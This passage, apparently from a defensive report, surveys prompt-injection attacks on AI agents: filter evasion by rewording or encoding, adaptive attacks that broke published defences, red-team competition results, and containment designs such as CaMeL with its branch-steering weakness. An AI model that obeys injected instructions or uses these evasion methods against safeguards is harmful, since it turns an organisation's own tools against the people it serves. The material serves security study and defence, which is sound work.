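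Training aims to make models prioritise instructions by their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program, including a stranger's, with full privileges. Developers therefore train models on invented conflicts between a more and a less privileged source, such as a user's request for a summary of a web page and instructions on that page to do something else. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the 2024 method from three levels of privilege to five and treats violations at the top, such as a tool's output overriding the platform's safety rules, as more severe.

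*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that ordinary training data have a similar effect, because they consist largely of conversations in which models obey their system prompts. This makes correct labelling more important. If the software around a model mistakenly gives a stranger's text a privileged label, or an attacker forges the label, the training makes the model more likely to obey that text.

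Organisations can screen text for injected instructions without changing the model. *RAISED* (2026) describes a set-up in which Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, scores each new piece of text that a tool returns. If the safety score is below 0.5, the software replaces the whole text with a notice that it has omitted a suspected injection. This keeps the instruction from reaching the agent's model, but a false alarm withholds an entire legitimate email or web page.

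False alarms are a serious problem for these products, which suppliers often sell as AI firewalls. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a comparison of publicly available detectors, left out two because they flagged every harmless passage of software documentation in one test set. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), which comes from the developer of a competing classifier, claims that Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged 96% of the harmless items in one collection and 98% in another.

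Even a much better filter can block more legitimate messages than attacks, because most messages are harmless. Suppose an assistant processes 10,000 emails a day and ten contain injected instructions. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other emails would stop nine attacks, miss one and withhold about 100 legitimate emails.

### Why a list of forbidden phrases fails

Antivirus software partly relies on signatures, which are patterns from known malicious files. Signatures work to some extent because criminals often send the same file to many victims, and because a criminal who alters a program has to make sure it still runs.

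An attacker can get past a list of forbidden phrases by rewording, translating or encoding an instruction. The instruction still works because the model responds to its meaning, not its exact characters. The attacker can also use another language model to produce thousands of versions at almost no cost. The list would also block innocent text, such as a manager's email telling staff to disregard her earlier instructions.

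A trained classifier does better than a list because it can recognise wording that resembles its training examples. However, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that many texts that got past detectors showed no obvious intention to override the user. One presented deleting a file as a company rule for rescheduling meetings. As with the forged refund approval, the text alone does not show whether the claim is true.

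### Defences tested against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested their defences against a fixed set of older attacks, or with automated attacks that weren't tailored to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence. Their automated attacks worked by trial and error. A program proposed candidate texts, tried them against the defence, scored the results and used the best candidates to produce the next round. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. For four of the defences, the paper gives both an earlier result and the result of an adaptive attack:

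| Defence | How it works | Against fixed or older attacks | Against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a test model from a secret task | Almost no missed attacks | Bypassed in every case |

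Screening did little better. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Prompt Guard, Google's Model Armor and a detector from Protect AI, and 71% of the time against a fourth classifier, PIGuard. StruQ, which trains a model to take instructions from only one channel, failed in every case. MELON, which runs an agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs, failed 76% of the time, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked. The remaining two defences, designed to stop jailbreaks, failed in at least 96% of cases.

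These percentages measure how often a long search ended with a working attack, so a 95% rate does not mean that 95 of every 100 malicious emails would succeed. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker a large computing budget and, against the classifiers, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. An outsider emailing a company would not see that score, but could test attacks on a filter that anyone can download, such as Prompt Guard, and send only the version that worked.

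Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. They object to treating a low success rate for old attacks as evidence of security. Automated attacks can also make a system look more secure than it is. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively broke every one.

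### A public competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public test of the models themselves, which also relied on human attackers. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran it as a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. British and American government institutes and several model developers helped to design it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

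In each scenario, an agent was carrying out an ordinary task, and the participant controlled part of one outside source, such as an email, a web page or a file. The agents used tools in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15 and operated a computer through its screen in eight. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the participant had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

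To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and also stay hidden from the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and in 34 scenarios a language model judged whether the agent's final answer gave the attack away. This requirement lowers the success rates, because it excludes attacks that did harm but left a clue in the answer. It also makes the successes more worrying for an organisation that expects its employees to notice when something has gone wrong.

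Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants found successful attacks against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Some attacks worked far beyond the scenario they were written for. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues also reran a selection of successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, but none that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who does not know which model a company uses therefore has good reason to practise on the most resistant one.

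More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and its attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time on Kimi K2, although the two models had similar science scores. The researchers attribute most of the variation to how each developer trained its models.

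The participants knew more than real attackers normally would, because they could read the whole conversation before writing their text and were told the exact action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked suppliers to turn off any filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one chance at the agent. They did not test attacks that develop over several exchanges. Newer models have since superseded those in the competition.

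### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 0.5%, 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of about 39%. At 8.5%, the probability would be more than 99.9%.

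Independence is doubtful, though, because an average can hide large differences between targets. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time across 100 companies. If every company is equally vulnerable, 100 independent attempts against any one of them have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If instead attacks always succeed against one company and never against the other 99, the average is still 1%, but an attacker who targets one of the 99 will never succeed. The competition showed some of this unevenness, since participants never broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios.

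The formula can be checked against published results for repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from particularly strong attacks, and VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. The other two rows come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on tests and risks published with the model.

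| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimated the risk every time. Its overestimate for Opus 4.5 grew from less than 5 percentage points at ten attempts to about 36 at 100, so the 39% for Opus 4.5 is probably too high for an attacker with one fixed goal. Repetition still helped the attacker considerably. It can help even when the wording stays the same, because the same text sometimes fails on one attempt and works on the next.

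The formula also does not account for learning. An attacker who discovers why one attempt failed can improve the next, and a template that works once may work on many other targets. But outside a test, each attempt gives the organisation another chance to notice.

### What developers report for newer models

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 includes results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and developers, using attacks from a later competition. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, chosen because they worked on several models. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark did best, at 16.5%. Schneier (2026) repeats these figures in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* but does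 not test them.

Because these attacks were already known, Anthropic also used attackers that improve through trial and error. The results below are for models using extended thinking, which means they reason at length before acting. The safeguards in the last column include probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, successful attempts | Opus 5, successful attempts | Opus 5, scenarios broken | The same with safeguards |
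|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 7.14% | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 31.5% | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In coding and computer use, switching from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 reduced failures more than adding safeguards did. Opus 4.8 with probes still failed in 2.09% of attempts in coding and 5.11% in computer use, more often than Opus 5 without probes. In browsing, the safeguards made more difference, cutting Opus 4.8's failure rate from 31.5% to 0.08%. The coding test may overstate Opus 5's resistance, because the automated attacker had practised on earlier models but not on Opus 5.

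The zero for browsing led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive, but it reflects the whole product rather than the model alone. Anthropic achieved it with its strongest safeguards, which include the probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. If the 129 scenarios are treated as a random sample of what attackers might do, a result of zero is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. The real uncertainty is larger because attackers choose their methods deliberately.

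OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports two tests. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. A high score was to be expected, because the attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and OpenAI had also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. Gray Swan ran the other test, using 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions. The probability that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards turned on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

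Other organisations have tested Google's Gemini models. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated their selected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's chart includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Anthropic warns that this result is not directly comparable because participants had developed some of the attacks against that model.

### Why these figures do not form a ranking

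The attack success rates for Opus 5 (2.0%) and Astra (8.5%) come from different tests, so they aren't comparable enough to show that Opus 5 is four times as safe. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's system card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Both companies used Gray Swan's attacks and allowed 15 attempts, but the selection of attacks differed. Opus 4.5's results vary even more in relative terms. Attacks on it succeeded in 0.5% of all attempts in the public competition, 2.5% of attempts using attacks that had already worked on at least one model, and 4.7% in the test that The Decoder reported.

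Developers also choose what to measure and how to present it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services. The card also gave the share of attacks resisted, not the share that succeeded. In the Gray Swan comparison, Anthropic tests its own models without additional safeguards but reaches competitors' models through public services that may include them. This probably makes competitors' models look more resistant than they are on their own.

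Even one company's results can be hard to compare over time. VentureBeat reports that in coding tests, none of 200 attack attempts on Opus 4.6 succeeded, but 7.03% of attempts on the later Opus 4.8 did. Opus 4.8 may be less resistant, but a harder test could also explain the increase.

The developers chose which figures to publish in their system cards, even those from Gray Swan, an outside company. Gray Swan works with the developers, and it gave those in its first competition the attacks that had succeeded against their own models. The developers may have trained later models on these attacks.

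Fully independent tests do not provide a common scale either. The study of agents based on 12 models by Li and colleagues, from Ant Group and three universities, found that agents often avoided harm without recognising that they were under attack. If a test measures only the outcome, an agent that was lucky or confused counts as safe. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Some disagreement was likely because the benchmarks covered three types of risk, but a good overall safety ranking is a poor guide to resistance against prompt injection.

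### What would show that the problem is solved

Comparisons between an old and a new model on the same test are more reliable than comparisons between companies, and they show large improvements at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Training can evidently remove many of the weaknesses that attackers exploited in earlier models. This is evidence against the view that the way language models work keeps attack success rates permanently high. It is consistent with David C's narrower claim that developers cannot reduce the risk to zero.

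Improvements may not carry over to newer models. In Anthropic's browsing test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview, but 29.7% against its successor, Mythos 5. The test appears to be the same, since both system cards give a rate of 31.5% for Opus 4.8. An organisation that moves its assistant to a newer model therefore needs to test the assistant again.

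A low success rate also offers less protection when there are many attacks. If an assistant receives 1,000 attacks a year and 0.2% succeed, the organisation should expect about two successful attacks a year, whether or not the attempts are independent. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the assistant can do without a person checking, as in David C's recruiting example.

A convincing demonstration that the problem is solved would resemble the competition, but with fewer restrictions on the attackers and with the product's normal safeguards turned on. Paid outsiders who know how the safeguards work would spend months attacking the product in email, coding and browsing tasks. Every attack would have to fail, even as the number of attempts per scenario rose from ten to 10,000, and the assistant would have to keep completing ordinary work. Nasr and colleagues rightly note that even such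 a test cannot prove a defence secure, because it can show only that these attackers failed to break it. If the product passed, though, an organisation could reasonably treat prompt injection as a rare flaw that its supplier will repair.

Much less evidence is needed to show that the problem remains. One reusable text that works against many installations of a current product would be enough, however many other attacks had failed. The published results already suggest that it does remain. With safeguards on, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in one in ten coding scenarios, and Astra's attack success rate was 8.5% within 15 attempts. Anthropic's browsing result comes closest to a solution, but the test allowed only ten attempts per scenario. When the company published the card, it was still setting up a bug bounty to reward outsiders for attacking Opus 5.

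## Whether limits on access can contain a successful attack

Some injected instructions still get past the best models and filters, and the harm they do depends on what the assistant can access. Organisations have long limited what people and programs can access, so conventional security practice is more useful here than it is for detection. Its main principle is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs.

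### Permissions that are harmless one at a time

Suppose a sales manager's assistant can read her mail to summarise messages, search the customer files to answer questions about contracts, and send replies to routine correspondence. An access review that considered each permission separately would approve all three. Together, they let anyone who knows the manager's address email the assistant and ask for the customer files.

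In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison argues that an assistant is open to data theft if it has access to private data, processes content that an attacker could have written, and can send data outside the organisation. A single tool can provide all three. Willison's example is a GitHub connector, through which an assistant could read a problem report that a stranger had filed on a public project, open the owner's private code, and publish some of that code in a proposed change. Programmers have good reason to want each of these functions.

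Data can leave in ways that are easy to overlook, such as Willison's examples of loading an image, as in EchoLeak, and showing a link that the user might click. He observes that suppliers usually fix these flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves, but they cannot do this for customers who connect tools from several sources themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, encourages customers to combine tools in this way.

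Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar test into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

The rule is wider than Willison's test because the words "change something" also cover attacks that delete files or make payments without stealing any data. Meta applies the rule to a mail assistant that an attacker tries to trick into forwarding the contents of an inbox. The developer can restrict the assistant to mail from trusted senders, run it without real private data, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, it has to have human supervision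 or some other reliable check.

An agent can also switch between combinations. It might research a subject on the open web without access to private data, then gain access to internal systems after the software turns off its external communication. The software must not turn communication back on in that session, because the text from the web is still in the context window.

The rule's effectiveness depends heavily on what counts as a new session. Meta describes it as one with a fresh context window, but an assistant with a memory may load text that a stranger planted weeks earlier. The rule also does not cover harm caused by the answer itself. In the bunq test, an assistant that could not send or change anything could still have shown the phishing message. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answers.

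### Lowering the assistant's privileges to the sender's

David C recommends a stricter rule, that an assistant's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The rule comes from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A company would not give a random outsider access to its privileged tools, so an assistant processing that outsider's email should not have access to them either.

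Suppose an employee asks a mail assistant to summarise a message from a stranger and then forward a contract to the company's lawyer. At first, the assistant can search the company's files and send mail in the employee's name. The stranger can do neither, so the software withdraws both tools for the rest of the session once the stranger's message enters the context window. If the message includes an instruction to send the contract elsewhere, the model may still produce the tool call, but the software will refuse it.

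The software will also block the employee's own request. It cannot distinguish that request from the stranger's, because both would reach it as tool calls from the same model. Even when the employee did ask for the contract to be sent, the stranger's text could have changed the recipient or the attachment. The employee has to start a new session or forward the contract by hand.

| What the employee asks for | What happens under the rule |
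|---|---|
| A summary of the stranger's message | The assistant provides it, in a form that cannot load outside images |
| Forwarding the contract to the lawyer, in the same session | The software refuses, which also stops the stranger from redirecting the contract |
| Forwarding the contract to the lawyer, in a new session | The assistant does it, provided that no outside text has entered the context window |
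| Sending the stranger the document she asks for | The software refuses, and the employee has to choose the file and the recipient |

The last row shows the real loss. Starting a new session does not help, because the assistant has to process the stranger's message to find out which document she wants. Much of the work people would like to give a mail assistant similarly requires it to read an outsider's message to find out what is being asked.

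The rule is even more restrictive when the assistant reads from mixed sources. If a search returns 20 messages and one came from outside, the assistant's privileges drop to the outsider's. An assistant with a normal mailbox would have hardly any privileges most of the time. If applied strictly, the rule would have prevented the bunq attack, but only by stopping the assistant from answering questions about incoming payments. A less disruptive approach is to track each piece of outside data and restrict only the actions that depend on it.

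### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich designed a system called CaMeL to do this. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant's work between two models. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the system with the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

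1. A privileged model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends a reminder to that address. It never receives the email itself.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and passes it to a quarantined model, which has no tools. That model has to return an email address and nothing else.
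3. The interpreter stores the address with labels that record where it came from and who may read it. The privileged model can refer to the address by name but does not receive it.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter compares the labels with the organisation's policy. If the policy allows mail only to trusted recipients and this address came from an untrusted email, the interpreter refuses or asks the user.

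If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the quarantined model may follow it, but the model can only return an address. The program is fixed in advance, like the command in a parameterised query, and has no step that forwards anything.

An attacker could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and Willison's 2023 design would have sent the reminder there. Willison credits Debenedetti and colleagues with finding this flaw, and they use the labels to fix it.

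*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that attacks in one category succeeded in 138 of 141 trials on the model MiMo-v2.5 when the policy checks were off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

With the checks off, two attacks succeeded despite the separation of plan and data, because a fixed plan offers no protection when the plan is to follow instructions in an untrusted file. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whichever instruction the file contained.

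### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Debenedetti and colleagues write that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. Two attacks succeeded in their own evaluation, according to *The LLMbda Calculus*. In one, a document directed a payment, a kind of attack they had excluded from the threats CaMeL was meant to stop. In the other, the assistant quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark's text-matching software counted this as a successful attack.

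Later tests by other researchers support the claim about security, but CaMeL completed less than a third of the tasks in them. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. *CapLite* (2026) tested it on small models, and *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) used newly generated attack cases.

| Test | Successful attacks with CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
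|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 without attacks, 195 of 629 with attacks | The SecureClaw design completed 59 of 97 and 356 of 629 |
| *CapLite* | 20 of 13,935 | About 29% with attacks | CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, an undefended agent 28,000 |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | 2.5% | 27.5% | 17.5% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent |

*SecureClaw* and *CapLite* present competing designs, and a rerun of CaMeL may not show it at its best. CaMeL's privileged model has to write the program that processes a tool's output before the tool has returned any, so it needs to know the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit these formats, and that CaMeL completes a reasonable number of tasks only after someone adds them. The paper calls adding them a modest job that an organisation can do once for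 a given set of tools.

The third test is probably small. Every reported rate is a multiple of 2.5%, so there may have been as few as 40 cases, and CaMeL's 2.5% may represent one attack. In the same test, PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove suspected injections, let 7.5% of attacks through but completed 90% of tasks. A company might reasonably prefer that result, but PromptArmor relies on a model to recognise the attack, and Nasr and colleagues found that such defences can do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. An attacker cannot add a step to CaMeL's program by rewording an email.

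The clearest comparison with an undefended system comes from agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents. This is difficult because such an agent normally looks at the screen before each action, but CaMeL's privileged model must not see the screen. The model therefore writes one long plan with a branch for each situation it can predict, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo.

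An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 109 automatically scored tasks without this isolation. With it, the agent completed 31 of them (28%) at the first attempt. Foerster and colleagues' headline figure of 57% counts a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded, so a user would need some way to tell which attempt had worked. The comparison with the undefended agent is somewhat unfair to CaMeL, because that agent would probably not complete all 109 tasks a second time. The agent used 1.88 times as many tokens with isolation as without it, a smaller increase than in the tests on small models.

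### Attacks that change the data and not the plan

Foerster and colleagues also found a weakness, which they call branch steering, in their own design. Almost every plan for using the web includes a step to close cookie notices, so an attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like one. The quarantined model reports the position of the fake button, and the program clicks there and opens the attacker's site, even though it carries out only steps that the privileged model wrote.

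Labels are little help here, because the same click could accept a cookie, delete a file or log in, depending on what is at that position. The researchers therefore left out CaMeL's policy checks and tried two others. One compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and the other had a second model confirm what the first had found. Attacks got past both, and the second model raised token use to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent. Even so, the attacker can use only actions that the plan contains, and redirecting a money transfer would require several coordinated deceptions.

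Office assistants have a similar weakness. If a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, the plan fixes the recipient, but a false calendar entry can change what the manager reads. A policy can block untrusted data from being sent to certain people, but it cannot verify that the data is true. The forged refund approval is another example of this weakness.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three more gaps. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so text that an employee pastes in from a website receives the employee's authority. An attacker may manipulate the output, as in the bunq test. Private data may also leak through a side channel, which is an observable effect of running the program, such as how long it takes.

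CaMeL's checks also apply to one action at a time. In an example from *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an agent for security analysts may disconnect a computer from the network only with the incident team's approval. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the program reached that step, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. CaMeL also has no natural way to require that the agent eventually close every incident it opens. The paper's addition to CaMeL checks the whole program before it runs and, if the program breaks a rule, asks the privileged model to repair it. The method has to simplify loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

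### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

An organisation does not need CaMeL if it can foresee most of what an assistant will do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
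|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Choose a permitted action, if the attacker controls the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it receives outside text | Change the content of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model examines each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get that one document misjudged |
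| Dual LLM | A model with tools refers to outside text by name, and a model without tools processes it | Alter what the model without tools returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Alter data in the program, unless a policy prevents it |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request from the context window once the model has acted on it | Influence the first step but not the final answer |

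In David C's recruiting example, the map-reduce design would score each CV in a separate model call that could return only a number. A candidate could raise his own score with hidden text, but could not change anyone else's or make the assistant send an email. The recruiter would lose little, because the model does not need to read the other CVs to score one.

The losses are greater for a programming assistant. In the safest version that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, for example with names limited to 30 characters. This probably removes any injected instruction, but it also removes the explanations and examples that programmers read documentation for.

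The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents based on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular applications and combining several designs.

### Separate identities and sandboxes

These designs control what a model's output can cause. Organisations can also restrict an agent from outside, with methods they already use for other software.

Many assistants work with the employee's own access, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person and task the agent is working for. The agent would then exchange a record of the task for a short-lived credential that covers one resource and one type of action. The Five Eyes agencies also ask for short-lived credentials.

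If an agent has its own identity, separate from the employee's, the organisation can give it less access than the employee has, tell the two apart in the logs, and cut off the agent without locking out the employee. A separate identity does not make the model less likely to follow a stranger's instruction. OpenAI warns that stopping a task does not by itself withdraw its access, because a credential that another service has already received may remain valid.

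Permissions also do not confine an agent to its assigned task. OpenAI imagines an agent that processes invoices and finds that a document-signing subscription is about to expire. The agent may be allowed to pay this supplier, and the amount may be within its limit, but nobody asked it to renew a contract. An injected instruction could likewise trigger a payment that is permitted but outside the task. The payment system therefore needs to check whether the payment belongs to the assigned task, or to require approval for any new commitment.

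A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend one for an agent that writes and runs code to analyse a company's databases. If injected text makes the agent write harmful code, that code cannot reach the rest of the company's systems. They expect this agent to remain just as useful in a sandbox, but private data can still leave through its answers and charts. They expect a programming assistant to be much less useful in a sandbox limited to trusted sources, because it needs outside code and documentation.

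OpenAI points out that the software connecting a model to its tools does not provide isolation automatically, so buyers should check that it exists. An agent that can run any command and contact any site may be able to get around restrictions on its individual tools.

### Why an approved website is still a way in

Restrictions on outgoing traffic are useful because an attacker has to get stolen data out. An organisation can limit an agent to a list of the sites it needs. The list fails if an approved site forwards requests to other sites, as in EchoLeak. OpenAI designed Safe Url to avoid this weakness.

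A list of approved sites is weaker protection against incoming attacks because, as Chen and colleagues warn, strangers can write on some of those sites. In the GitHub example, the stranger's text came in and the private code went out through the same approved site.

Organisations can easily miss this in testing. Most published tests put malicious text on mock pages, which an agent restricted to approved sites would never open. Chen and colleagues built a tool that sits between the agent and the internet and adds malicious text to genuine pages from approved sites. It can draw on 820 injections from six published collections and place them at six points in a page. A separate program records whether the agent then tries to contact an outside address. Chen and colleagues do not report how often agents failed.

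The company can ask the site's owner to remove comments, or have the software pass only the main article to the agent, but no part of a page that many people edit is sure to be safe. If the agent needs such pages, the remaining protection is to keep private data or consequential actions out of the session in which it reads them.

### Approval by a person

Most of these methods rely on a person to approve actions the software cannot safely allow or refuse. Meta requires supervision for agents with all three properties, and CaMeL can ask the user about an unfamiliar recipient. Approval suits a mail assistant fairly well, because the user expects an email to go out and can check it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that checking is easier on a desktop computer than through a voice interface.

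Even an attentive person can miss an attack. An email may contain private data encoded in invisible characters. A programming assistant may add a reference to a malicious package and leave the programmer to install it later. Exempting apparently safe actions from approval is also risky. If the assistant can message colleagues without approval, an attacker cannot use those messages to send data outside the organisation, but could use them to ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert.

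Employees also become less attentive the more requests they review. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 results from an attack. The employee would see a malicious request about once every 20 working days. A more useful assistant takes more actions, so it asks for approval more often.

The evidence for approval fatigue is mostly indirect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research from 2008 to 2019 on mental fatigue, app privacy notifications and reliance on computer-generated advice. This research suggests that people stop reading notices they find annoying, and that non-experts often trust an algorithm's output too much. Willison adds the case of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. None of this evidence measures how often people approve a harmful action by an AI agent, so an organisation cannot assume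 that requiring approval stops any particular share of attacks.

An organisation can make approval requests more informative and less frequent. OpenAI advises showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the data or system it affects and the destination, as well as the tool's name. Ordinary software should produce this description from the tool call, because a model under an attacker's influence could describe the action misleadingly. Routine actions within fixed limits, such as small refunds, can go ahead without approval, so that requests stay rare enough for reviewers to give them attention.

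### Which assistants can bear the cost

Containment works better than detection against a determined attacker, but it takes more computing and more work. In the tests on small models, CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Someone also has to write the policies, keep them up to date and document every tool's output. OpenAI warns that if the restrictions get in the way of legitimate work, employees may turn to tools that the company controls less.

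The biggest drawback of limiting access is usually the work the assistant can no longer do, which varies with the job. A customer-service assistant that chooses among a few fixed actions loses almost nothing, because its developers can list those actions in advance. Limits also suit invoice sorting and CV scoring, because the model can examine each document separately and return a category or a number. The main remaining problem is false information in the documents, which organisations already had to deal with before they used AI.

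Assistants that work only on material written by employees can have wider access. Meta describes an internal programming agent that is allowed to change live systems because the software filters everything it processes by author. The agent cannot use most of the web, and the company must know who wrote each file, including any text an employee copied from outside.

A mail assistant can still be useful if it only summarises and drafts. The employee then chooses the recipient and attachments and sends the message. This takes a few more seconds, but it prevents text in a stranger's email from making the assistant send out company files. The product also has to block external images and unapproved links in the assistant's answers, or it will have the weakness that EchoLeak exploited.

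Any of the available limits would stop an agent from doing part of its job if that job is to answer strangers' requests unattended, using private files and its own judgement about what to send. Meta concedes that such background processes are hard to fit into its rule, because there may be nobody to ask for approval. An organisation that wants such an agent has to either accept the risk that the model will follow the wrong person's instructions or give the agent only files whose loss it could tolerate.

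## How far attacks have moved from demonstration to use

Limiting an assistant costs an organisation some of the work it bought the assistant to do. Whether that cost is worthwhile depends partly on how often anyone attacks an assistant in earnest. Press reports of attacks "in the wild" cover anything from a joke hidden in a web page to a stolen credential, so the evidence needs grading:

- Planted text: somebody has put instructions for AI systems where one may process them, for whatever purpose.
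- Attempted attack: somebody has aimed such instructions at assistants in real use in order to do harm.
- Successful attack: an assistant in real use, not in a test, followed the instructions.
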